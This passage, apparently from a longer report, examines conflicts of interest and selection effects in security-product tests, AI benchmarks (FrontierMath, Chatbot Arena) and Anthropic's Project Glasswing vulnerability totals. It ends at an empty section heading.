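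These rules address the main fault in the Falcon test. A vendor with notice can point out that a feature is off before the laboratory publishes, and a reader who knows who paid can judge the result accordingly. The rules also allow tests that a vendor did not request. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) lists eight tested products, marking Avast and Avira as participants and the other six, among them Microsoft, ESET and Symantec, only as "included".

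The standard does much less to address the choice of tester. Vendors can still decide which laboratories to pay, and a laboratory that discloses its fee still has a financial interest in being hired again. The notice requirement covers only public tests, so a vendor can commission a private test and, if it dislikes the result, never disclose that the test took place. Notice also gives vendors time to prepare their products for the attacks in the test plan, which helps customers if the improvements last but misleads them if they apply only to the test. Complying with AMTSO's rules also does not exempt a laboratory from a licence that bans testing.

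### MITRE's test without a winner

MITRE, an American nonprofit that does much of its work for the US government, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods real attackers use. For its yearly ATT&CK Evaluations, its staff choose known hacking groups and imitate their methods to attack a test network protected by a vendor's product. Vendors enter voluntarily and must make engineers available for the work. MITRE stated when it released the 2022 results that vendors also pay for the evaluations.

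Before the test, MITRE names the attackers and gives vendors a document on the techniques in scope. However, Lex Crumpton, who leads the technical work, told Dark Reading in an interview republished by MITRE that vendors do not know which of those techniques MITRE will use. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* explains that after the first detection rounds, vendors have a day to change settings and repeat attacks. MITRE marks any detection that followed a change of settings. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* advises readers not to judge a product by those detections, because real security teams cannot rerun an attack they missed.

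MITRE publishes the results for each product but does not rank them. *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations*, from MITRE Engenuity, the foundation that used to run the programme, describes the work as a collaboration with each vendor and "not a competitive analysis". A single score would hide differences in what buyers need. A bank with a large security team may want a record of everything, while a small firm may prefer a few alerts it can trust. Without an official ranking, however, vendors make their own claims about which product won.

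In 2022 SentinelOne advertised 108 detections out of 109 in the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations. TechSpective's *Who Wins the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (2022) said Cybereason had achieved the best results in the programme's history, with "no spin or creative manipulation", and ended with an invitation to Cybereason's webinar. A year later only Palo Alto Networks claimed a perfect score, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100 per cent coverage. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) traces the disagreement to what each company counted. Some products had logged certain attack steps without raising an alert, and CrowdStrike and Microsoft counted those steps as covered.

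Suppose an attack has 100 steps. One product logs all of them and raises alerts for 80. Another raises alerts for 90 and has no record of the other 10. The first vendor can truthfully advertise complete visibility, and the second can advertise more alerts.

MITRE made its test harder in 2024 by adding harmless activity and counting alerts. William Booth, who managed the evaluations, said in remarks republished by MITRE that some products had higher false alarm rates than detection rates. Techzine reports that some vendors used settings that turned all kinds of background noise into alerts and would have overwhelmed a real security team. Vendors continued to advertise their results. Viscusi's *SentinelOne Excels in 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* credited the company with catching all 80 simulated attacks, and Palo Alto Networks later claimed 100 per cent detection in both the 2023 and 2024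 rounds.

### The withdrawals of 2025

Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would skip that year's MITRE evaluations, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on 12 September. All three wanted their engineers to work on product development instead. Microsoft had advertised its result as recently as December 2024, as Infosecurity Magazine notes in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025).

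Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, acknowledged that taking part was expensive and that MITRE might have made the test too hard. He also regretted that a yearly forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives had lapsed. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, which kept taking part, called the evaluations "vendor theater" and said companies spent heavily on them for publicity without improving security. He also thought the tests had become outdated and too focused on endpoints. Techzine reports a complaint that in the 2024 round, credit for some steps depended on success at an earlier one, so a product could lose credit twice for a single missed alert.

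The number of vendors fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Average detection, which Techzine puts at 73 per cent in 2023, rose to almost 100 per cent in 2025, and Techzine suggests this happened because weaker participants had left. That cannot fully explain the rise, because two of the best-known vendors that left had just advertised perfect results. A vendor with a perfect score has little to gain from another round, since it cannot improve and might do worse. Vendors can also skip a year, as CrowdStrike did in 2024 before returning in 2025 and reporting 100 per cent detection. A buyer who sees only the rounds each vendor chose to enter therefore gets a flattering sample, even if MITRE measured every round correctly.

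### Repairs and a rival in 2026

MITRE spent much of 2026 trying to persuade vendors to return. It had promised to revive the forum, and in February it formed an advisory council for the wider ATT&CK programme (MITRE, 2026). In March it invited vendors to an information session about the new round. *RSAC Conference 2026* (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2026) advertised the round as having "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results". A common score would make it harder for several vendors to each claim they had won. It might also deter vendors that expect to score poorly, and MITRE still depends on vendors to enter.

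Some vendors went to a competing test, PIVOT, which SE Labs launched on 15 September. It runs for six months, imitates known hacking groups and follows each attack from start to finish. According to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026), Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos had signed up. SE Labs planned to publish the results in January 2027, after showing them to the vendors so that they could fix weaknesses. It also promised to give the underlying evidence to analysts at the research firms Gartner and Forrester before publication. Outside analysts can catch a misreading of the data, but there would still be no results for vendors that did not take part.

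PIVOT began with a private pilot that SE Labs ran for a group of vendors, whose comments helped shape the public version. Cisco and Trend Micro took part in the pilot but are not among the public participants listed in SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics*. Their absence may be unrelated to how they performed, but buyers don't have the pilot results to check.

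## FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena: privileged access to AI benchmarks

A security vendor that commissions a private test can use it to prepare for the public one. In 2024 and 2025, some AI developers had a similar advantage on two well-known benchmarks. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and had most of the solutions. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on chatbots' answers, large developers tested many unreleased versions of a model, and the scores of the versions they dropped were never published.

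### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The problems were unpublished, so they could not have been in the models' training data. Leading models scored less than 2 per cent. On 20 December, OpenAI presented its new o3 model with a score of just over 25 per cent (Fortune, 2025).

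Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, and it did not yet explain what OpenAI had received in return. In January 2025 one of Epoch's contractors complained in an online forum that the mathematicians had not known about the connection to OpenAI. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised, and Epoch published the main terms of its agreement with OpenAI.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It had the solutions to all but a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November launch but received only ahead of the o3 announcement.

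The contract did not stop Epoch from telling its contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch told some of them, without naming the company, but did not tell many others. Those mathematicians could not choose whether to write problems for an AI developer, or for OpenAI in particular. Besiroglu said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

Epoch took the money because hundreds of very hard problems cost a lot to produce. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot, and Epoch approached several possible funders before it reached a deal with OpenAI. Epoch also argued that working with a company makes a benchmark more useful to the field. None of this required secrecy, and naming OpenAI in the first announcement would have done Epoch little harm.

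### What the dispute means for o3's score

Epoch has acknowledged that the disclosure was late and the access unequal. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and a model that had memorised the solutions would probably have scored well above o3's 25 per cent. OpenAI denied training on them, and Besiroglu said the company had agreed verbally not to, but outsiders had no way to check whether it kept that agreement.

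A developer can benefit from having a benchmark's problems and answers even if it never trains on them. It can score many versions of a model and keep the best, or adjust a model's instructions and thinking time until the score rises. Some of the gain will apply only to that test. OpenAI also denied using FrontierMath to guide o3's development. But it could have run the test as often as it liked, while a rival such as Google depended on Epoch to run it.

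OpenAI had measured the 25 per cent score itself. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine, but said that Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on problems OpenAI had not seen. The 50 held-out problems were meant for this test, although OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

A held-out set of 50 problems can expose only a large distortion. If a model can solve 25 per cent of such problems, luck will typically move its score on the set by about 6 percentage points in either direction. A model that had memorised the solutions to the other problems would probably do visibly worse on the held-out set, but if careful tuning had raised its score on the others by only 5 points, the drop would be hard to distinguish from bad luck.

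OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but Epoch AI later conceded that OpenAI's sole access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". Epoch promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, disclose sponsorship without waiting for complaints, and give AI companies equal access, either by publishing the problems or by charging any company a fee to use them. The existing deal did not change, and OpenAI was still the only developer with access while Epoch prepared Tier 4, a harder set of problems. In September 2026 Epoch declared that tier saturated, the usual term for a test that has become too easy to tell the best models apart.

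### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its operators later formed a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. A user types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

The operators turn these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rate players in games and sports. It gives each model *i* a positive strength π*ᵢ* and estimates the chance that it beats model *j* as:

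P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

A win over a strong opponent therefore raises a score more than a win over a weak one. Arena can compare two models that have never been matched directly if a chain of shared opponents connects them. It reports strengths on a scale like the chess rating scale. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64 per cent of their contests, and a model 10 points ahead should win just over 51 per cent.

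Chatbot Arena users keep asking new questions, so no developer can hold all the answers in advance. However, the ranking method relies on the votes being a fair sample of how each model performs. A developer that tests many versions and releases the one with the best score biases that sample, even if every voter is honest.

### The private versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million Arena contests involving 243 models from 42 developers, and sampled live contests from January to March 2025 to identify models that developers were testing under codenames. Meta had 27 such models on the main leaderboard in March, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none.

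Arena gave developers their private results and published scores only for models the developers released. Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the version of a model on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

Extra versions also gave developers more data, because a developer can collect the questions that users put to its models. By the paper's estimates, Google received 19.2 per cent of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent. Arena also showed some developers' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of contests, compared with a maximum of 3.3 per cent for Reka, a small startup.

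Singh and colleagues tested how much such data helps by training three copies of a small model that differed only in how much Arena data they used. They compared each copy with one of Meta's models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions taken from Arena, with another AI model as the judge. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5 per cent of the time, and the copy trained on 70 per cent Arena data won 49.9 per cent. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, their scores were 66.5 and 65.9 per cent, so the Arena data had improved the model's performance on Arena-style questions but not its general knowledge.

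Repeated questions may be part of the reason. Users repeated 7.3 per cent of the December 2024 questions word for word in January. Developers with a large sample of one month's questions had therefore seen some of the next month's test.

Critics could say the paper has a conflict of interest of its own, because many of its authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena. They began asking questions when they noticed that one of Cohere's models seldom appeared in contests. They disclosed this history, and their co-authors included researchers at Princeton, Stanford and MIT. Some of their evidence came from Cohere's private records, but much of it came from data Arena had published, which others could check.

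### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model under different codenames. Each has a true score of 1,300, but measured scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the best copy will score about 1,320. It will usually rank above a stronger rival that has a true score of 1,310 but enters only once.

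The selection effect is the same as in the example of the nine honest evaluators, but here the developer chooses among its own attempts. New votes reduce the effect. If the winning copy collects as many votes after release as before, its score will be about 1,300 based on the new votes alone and about 1,310 based on all its votes.

In practice the versions differ, so the developer is partly choosing a better model. Suppose their true scores also vary, again with a standard deviation of 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, and the best of 27 will score about 1,328, which is 28 points more than a developer with only one attempt would expect. Half of that lead is luck, which new votes will remove, but the chosen version will still have a true score of about 1,314.

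Even a real advantage on Arena is an advantage only with its voters. Many of them are software developers, whose tastes and questions may differ from those of a company's customers.

Singh and colleagues tried the strategy on a small scale. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

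### The operators' reply

The operators first replied that they had designed the policy to stop developers from reporting their highest test score, since Chatbot Arena published only the released model's score. The programmer Simon Willison found this disappointing because a developer could still submit dozens of models, publish only the winner and hide the rest. He added that the hidden scores would have helped the public judge how well each company was doing at building useful models.

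In a longer response, Arena defended private testing as a way to help developers find their best model. It estimated the inflation at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected fresh votes to reduce it to zero. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators objected that the paper's simulation confused luck with real differences between versions, and argued that the simulated gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

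The operators' estimate of how much luck can raise a score was largely right. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models and no ties, the Bradley-Terry formula implies a standard deviation of about 6 points in a model's score. The best of 50 identical copies would then score about 14 points too high. The paper's figures for the simulation are also inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

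But 11 points can move a model past several close competitors, and the estimate leaves out the benefit of choosing among versions that really differ. Arena was also right that the scores of Cohere's two identical copies were within the normal margin of error, but developers with many attempts benefit from that variation.

Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many versions as Arena had capacity to test, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. It also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the leaderboard, had indeed published rules that limited the leaderboard to models available to outsiders. However, Arena also promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that developers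 could test several versions at once. A small laboratory reading the earlier rules might not have realised that it could.

The operators also disputed a figure of 8.8 per cent for open models' share of Arena, giving their own as 40.9 per cent. Most of the difference comes from definitions. The paper counted fully open-source models (8.9 per cent) separately from open-weight models (29.7 per cent), and the two add up to 38.6 per cent. The operators' objection to the training experiment is stronger, because ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, while Arena uses human voters and new questions.

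### What changed in the rules

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and cap the number of versions a developer could test at once, for example at three. Arena did neither. On 27 May 2025 LMArena changed its policy to state openly that all developers could test multiple versions. If a developer had tested more than 10 at once, LMArena would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes.

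That September, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, LMArena extended the warning to any model that had first appeared anonymously, tagging it "preliminary" until it had enough fresh votes. The tag accounts for the possibility that a model's early score was lucky, but it does not show how many versions the developer tried.

LMArena did adopt another of the paper's recommendations, promising a public list of retired models from June 2025. The researchers had found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although LMArena had officially retired only 47. This can distort a ranking, because a model that stops appearing keeps a score based on old questions while users' questions change.

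Arena also promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce the scores. By April 2026 the rules no longer included that promise. In *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena committed to releasing only "a fraction of the data". To address the concern about mismatched models, the same rules require a developer that wants a score at the time of an early release on Arena to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the score if the two differ.

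Under the latest rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately, and withdraw an unreleased model at any point. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test and Arena will publish the score. Arena also gives developers conversation data from their private tests to help them improve their models, so a company that tests more versions can still learn more about what Arena's voters like.

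### Income from the companies being ranked

LMArena's operators announced in April 2025 that they were forming a company. They had not settled on a business model, but they expected AI companies to want "neutral and reliable evaluation services". That September, LMArena launched AI Evaluations, a paid service for AI developers and other businesses. Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, which all have their own models.

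Arena's annualised revenue (recent income projected over a full year) rose from $30 million around the start of 2026 to $100 million by June. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that this income is not recurring and depends on how much customers use the service. A developer unhappy with its ranking could therefore cut its spending without waiting for a contract to end.

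Arena also raised $200 million from investors in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). That money would help it survive the loss of a customer, but investors who bought in at that valuation will expect sales to keep growing, and AI developers are among the main buyers.

There is no public evidence that a payment has changed a model's rank. Favouring a customer would be harder for Arena than for a laboratory that scores products itself, because the public casts the votes. Arena's business would also be at risk if users stopped trusting the leaderboard. The conflict of interest is more serious where Arena itself decides how many private versions to allow, how often to show each model, and how much data to release. A limit of three versions per developer would reduce the testing that large customers can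 do.

Other benchmark operators also depend on developers for revenue. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Design Arena, another public leaderboard, reached $60 million in annualised revenue in July 2026, mostly from contracts with leading AI developers. Those developers pay for private evaluations, data on users' preferences and benchmark results timed to their model launches.

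## Project Glasswing: chosen partners, free usage and published findings

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it had decided not to release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, which are programs that use vulnerabilities to break into or take control of a system. Through a partner programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to a group of organisations first so that they could repair their own software. The partners' results became an important part of the public evidence of what the model could do. Anthropic chose the partners, covered the cost of their usage and announced the combined totals.

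### Why Anthropic restricted the model

One of Anthropic's own tests shows the ability that worried it, which was turning vulnerabilities into working exploits. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, the company took 50 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs websites' code and gave each model five attempts at each. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of its 250 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, produced two. The test was easier than a real attack because every attempt began with a crash that somebody had already found, and because Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox, which normally contains such attacks.

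In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave this skill as one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting access. They were most concerned that the model could also combine several steps into a complete attack.

Defenders needed time because a patch, the update that fixes a flaw, takes a while to write and longer to reach every computer. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic did not yet have strong enough safeguards of its own. By August it had released Claude Fable 5, a public version of a later Mythos model with the riskier security work blocked.

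In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) observed that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he expected the caution to prove justified. He quoted developers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who said that AI-generated vulnerability reports had recently gone from mostly worthless to often very good.

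Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* said that Anthropic appeared to be acting responsibly, but argued that fifty companies could not replace the expertise of the whole research community. Specialists in medical devices or industrial control systems, for example, might find flaws that a large software company would miss. An outside body could also have chosen the users, though setting one up would have taken time. Anthropic itself suggested at launch that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work.

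### Members, credits and prices

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners. Nine were technology companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple, Cisco, Broadcom, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The others were the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

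Anthropic promised these participants up to $100 million in usage credits. An equal split among about 50 organisations would give each up to about $2 million, but Anthropic did not publish the actual split. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since developers normally charge more than it costs them to run the model.

Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. At those prices, a scan that read 40 million tokens and wrote 8 million would cost $2,000.

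Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash to groups that support open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse. It gave $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Anthropic intended the money to help maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after open-source projects, respond to the new reports.

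On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). If the original credits had to cover all 200 or so participants, the average per participant would fall to about $500,000.

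Anthropic selected the new members based on how much damage an attack on their code could do. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to decide who needs help first, but it makes the partners unrepresentative of software users in general. Large, old and complicated systems may hold more undiscovered flaws than a typical company's software, and their owners can afford staff to look for them.

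In October Anthropic opened three tiers of access to security professionals who pass its checks and said it would move the existing Glasswing members into one of them.

### Partners with other ties to Anthropic

At least four of the launch partners are also investors in Anthropic: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell its models through their cloud services, and participants could use Mythos Preview through any of those services. All four companies benefit as investors if the public thinks highly of the model, and the three resellers also benefit if customers buy it.

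Other partners, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and Broadcom, sell security products, as does Microsoft, and customers may buy more of them if they expect attackers to have powerful AI. Anthropic said in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that many of its partners, which it did not name, had already built security products on its Claude Opus models, and that it was working with them to add Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Vendors have a reason to praise Claude if they advertise products built on it.

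Partners also had a reason to report fewer flaws, because a company that reports hundreds of serious flaws found by Mythos Preview is admitting that its own products contained them. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, so they gain less from praising Anthropic's than an investor without competing models would. These ties are conflicts of interest, but they would not all bias results the same way, and no public evidence shows that any of them changed a reported figure.

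### From a scan to a published total

Glasswing's totals combine two kinds of work. Partners scanned their own software, while Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Step | Partners' own software | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | The partner | Anthropic |
| First severity rating | Not explained | Claude |
| Checking | The partner, sometimes with outside help | One of six security firms, occasionally Anthropic, or nobody before the report goes out |
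| Reporting to whoever can fix it | The partner's own staff | Anthropic or a security firm, to the maintainer |
| Fixing | The partner | The maintainer |
| Announcing the total | Anthropic | Anthropic |

In the programme's first update, on 22 May, Anthropic said that after one month its partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two of four levels. It gave one detailed example, the internet company Cloudflare, which had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not explain how the other partners' findings made up the rest of the 10,000, or whether all the partners had used the same severity scale.

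Anthropic withheld details because many of the flaws had no patch yet, and describing them could help attackers. By convention, researchers keep a new vulnerability private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. The same concern could justify withholding the number of findings for each named partner, since it would show attackers where to look. But Anthropic could have published these counts without names, along with how many findings a person had confirmed.

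Outsiders can learn much more about the open-source findings. Claude finds a suspected flaw and gives it a first severity rating. One of the six firms then reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real, rates it again and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic sends unchecked findings directly to maintainers who ask for them. The maintainer decides whether to fix the flaw and whether to publish a security advisory, which is a public notice of the flaw.

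### The projection of nearly 3,900 serious flaws

By 22 May, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202, or 28 per cent. They judged 1,587 to be real (90.6 per cent) and 1,094 to be real and also high or critical (62.4 per cent). Anthropic then applied the last rate to all 6,202:

6,202 × (1,094 / 1,752) ≈ 3,873

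This is the source of its statement that the model was "on track to have surfaced nearly 3,900" such flaws, even if it found nothing more. The unrounded figure is 3,873, of which only 1,094 had passed a check. The other 2,779 are a forecast of how many of the 4,450 findings that nobody had yet reviewed would pass.

If the reviewed findings were a random sample of the 6,202, this estimate would have a margin of error of about 120. If reviewers had started with the most convincing reports, the error could be far larger. For example, if only 31.2 per cent of the remaining findings held up, half the rate among those reviewed, the total would be about 2,480. The estimate could also be too low, since it leaves out any serious flaws among the 16,817 findings that the model had rated medium or low.

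The 1,094 confirmed flaws alone would be a remarkable result for a few months' work. The extrapolation is the weak part of the claim, and Anthropic could have strengthened it with little extra work. Checking a random sample of 200 unreviewed findings would have been enough to estimate the confirmation rate for all of them to within about 7 percentage points.

### How reviewers chose and judged the findings

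Anthropic says on its disclosure dashboard (2026), a web page that tracks the open-source findings, that it gives priority to critical and high-severity flaws. The May numbers support this. According to Help Net Security, outside firms had by then reviewed 1,900 findings across all severities. Nearly all of these must have come from the group the model had rated high or critical, although that group made up only 27 per cent of all findings.

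Anthropic does not explain there how it chose among findings with the same rating. Echo, a software supply chain security company whose analysis Help Net Security reported, thought the reviewed cases were unlikely to be a random sample and that the 90.8 per cent it calculated for all severities might only show how good the best candidates were. Echo has a commercial interest in the subject too, but its objection rests on ordinary sampling theory.

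A "valid" finding may also be less useful than the word suggests. Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* (2026) that the category includes flaws someone had already reported and real flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because an attacker could rarely reach the faulty code. Anthropic includes them because the outside firms can confirm that a bug exists before anyone knows what the maintainer will do. The count of valid findings is a reasonable measure of whether the model reports bugs that don't exist, but it overstates how many new and useful discoveries the model made.

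The model's severity ratings were less accurate. Echo examined 27 published flaws with entries in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of known vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had rated eight of them critical, and independent scorers and maintainers agreed on only one. They lowered 13 of the 27 ratings and raised one. The model also rated a flaw in Temporal, a program for coordinating tasks across servers, as critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A scanner can rarely tell from code alone how people will set up a system, so this kind of mistake is hard to avoid.

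The downgrades affect claims about critical flaws more than they affect the 3,900 figure. Across Echo's 27 cases, the number rated high or critical fell from 23 to 17, and the number rated critical fell from eight to one. Quoting high and critical flaws as a single figure may therefore exaggerate the danger.

### Who hired the six firms

Anthropic says it "engaged" the six security firms, which suggests it pays them, but neither its dashboard nor its glossary states the fee or who pays it. A fee for each confirmed flaw would give a firm an immediate reason to approve doubtful findings, while a flat fee for each finding reviewed would not. Under either arrangement, a firm may hope that Anthropic will hire it again.

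The reviewers rejected or downgraded 658 (38 per cent) of the 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, which does not suggest that they approved findings automatically. Maintainers can also contradict a reviewer, and they have no obvious interest in favouring Anthropic, because every false report wastes their time. Unlike the Gujarat auditors, the firms work on code that any other expert can inspect, at least once the details are public.

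The greater weakness is that maintainers had received relatively few findings. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which preserves the page's wording as of 22 May, shows that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97. Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that only 467 of the reports had been checked before they were sent, while the other 1,129 had gone straight to maintainers.

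Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the low number of patches strange and objected that Anthropic was asking readers to trust it without the details. Anthropic had given three explanations in its update: most reports were still within the 90-day period, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and volunteers were struggling with the volume. Several maintainers had asked it to slow down. These reasons are plausible, especially the last, and a low patch count is not evidence that the flaws were imaginary. With so few patches, though, the totals in May depended mainly on Anthropic's model and the firms it had engaged.

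### The record by November

Anthropic's ledger of findings lets outsiders check some of its claims later. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from a file that describes the flaw. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic can publish the file, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the description. But the hash does not show that the flaw is real, and the ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records.

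Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, found the ledger incomplete in its first weeks. It showed 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories, and ten findings remained undisclosed after the 90-day deadline. In several cases a patch appeared to predate the report, so the maintainer or another researcher may have found the flaw first. Garrity also noted that a FreeBSD vulnerability Anthropic had publicised at launch was missing, though it is now on the dashboard.

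By 2 November, Mythos Preview and other Claude models had found 37,966 suspected flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about a sixth, and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those as real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, 63 per cent of them directly from Anthropic, and had patched 629 of the reported flaws, or 12 per cent, up from 6 per cent in May. Anthropic says the number of patches is a more reliable but slower measure of impact than the number of confirmed findings.

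That month Anthropic also lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates. It disclosed the correction on the glossary page. The error shows how easily an automated search can inflate a count, even when the publisher is willing to correct it.

### No baseline and no bill

A count of vulnerabilities does not measure how much the model contributed to finding them. If fifty companies receive a free tool and assign staff to look for flaws, they will probably find more than they did the month before, even if the tool is ordinary. A fair test would have given some teams Mythos Preview and others an older model, with the same code, staffing and budget.

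Anthropic reported that several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. It also reported that Mozilla had found more than ten times as many bugs in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how much effort went into each search in either comparison. In its paper *Project Glasswing*, Cloudflare declined to rank Mythos Preview against earlier models because it considered the model a different kind of tool and thought a fair comparison would be difficult.

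Anthropic's update also cited larger security releases from Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, but companies may fix more bugs for several reasons at once. SecurityWeek said it was unclear whether a recent rise in vulnerabilities found in Google's Chrome browser was due to Mythos, Google's own AI tools or both.

In the programme's early weeks, public CVE records rarely showed which flaws Glasswing had found. VulnCheck found 75 entries that mentioned Anthropic, of which 40 credited Anthropic's researchers and only one named Glasswing. These records probably understate the programme's effect, since companies often fix flaws in their own software without naming the tool that found them. Outsiders therefore cannot use CVE credits to check Anthropic's total.

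The cost is equally hard to establish. If partners had used all $100 million of credits to find 10,000 serious flaws, the model would have cost $10,000 a flaw at list prices. That is an upper limit on the model's cost, because partners almost certainly used much less in the first month. It excludes the staff who had to sort real findings from false ones, probably a considerable expense. Without figures for credits used and staff time, a company deciding whether to pay for Mythos after its credits expire cannot tell whether the same money would find more flaws if spent on a cheaper model or human testers.

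In a briefing for company boards, the security blog flyingpenguin (2026) advised them not to pay Anthropic extra for the model's security skills until someone had verified them independently. It also advised them to ask any AI security vendor for reproducible flaws that had been fixed, rather than a count generated by a model. That is a good request for any buyer to make. Independent verification became easier to obtain as outside testers published their own results.

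### Confidentiality and what partners said

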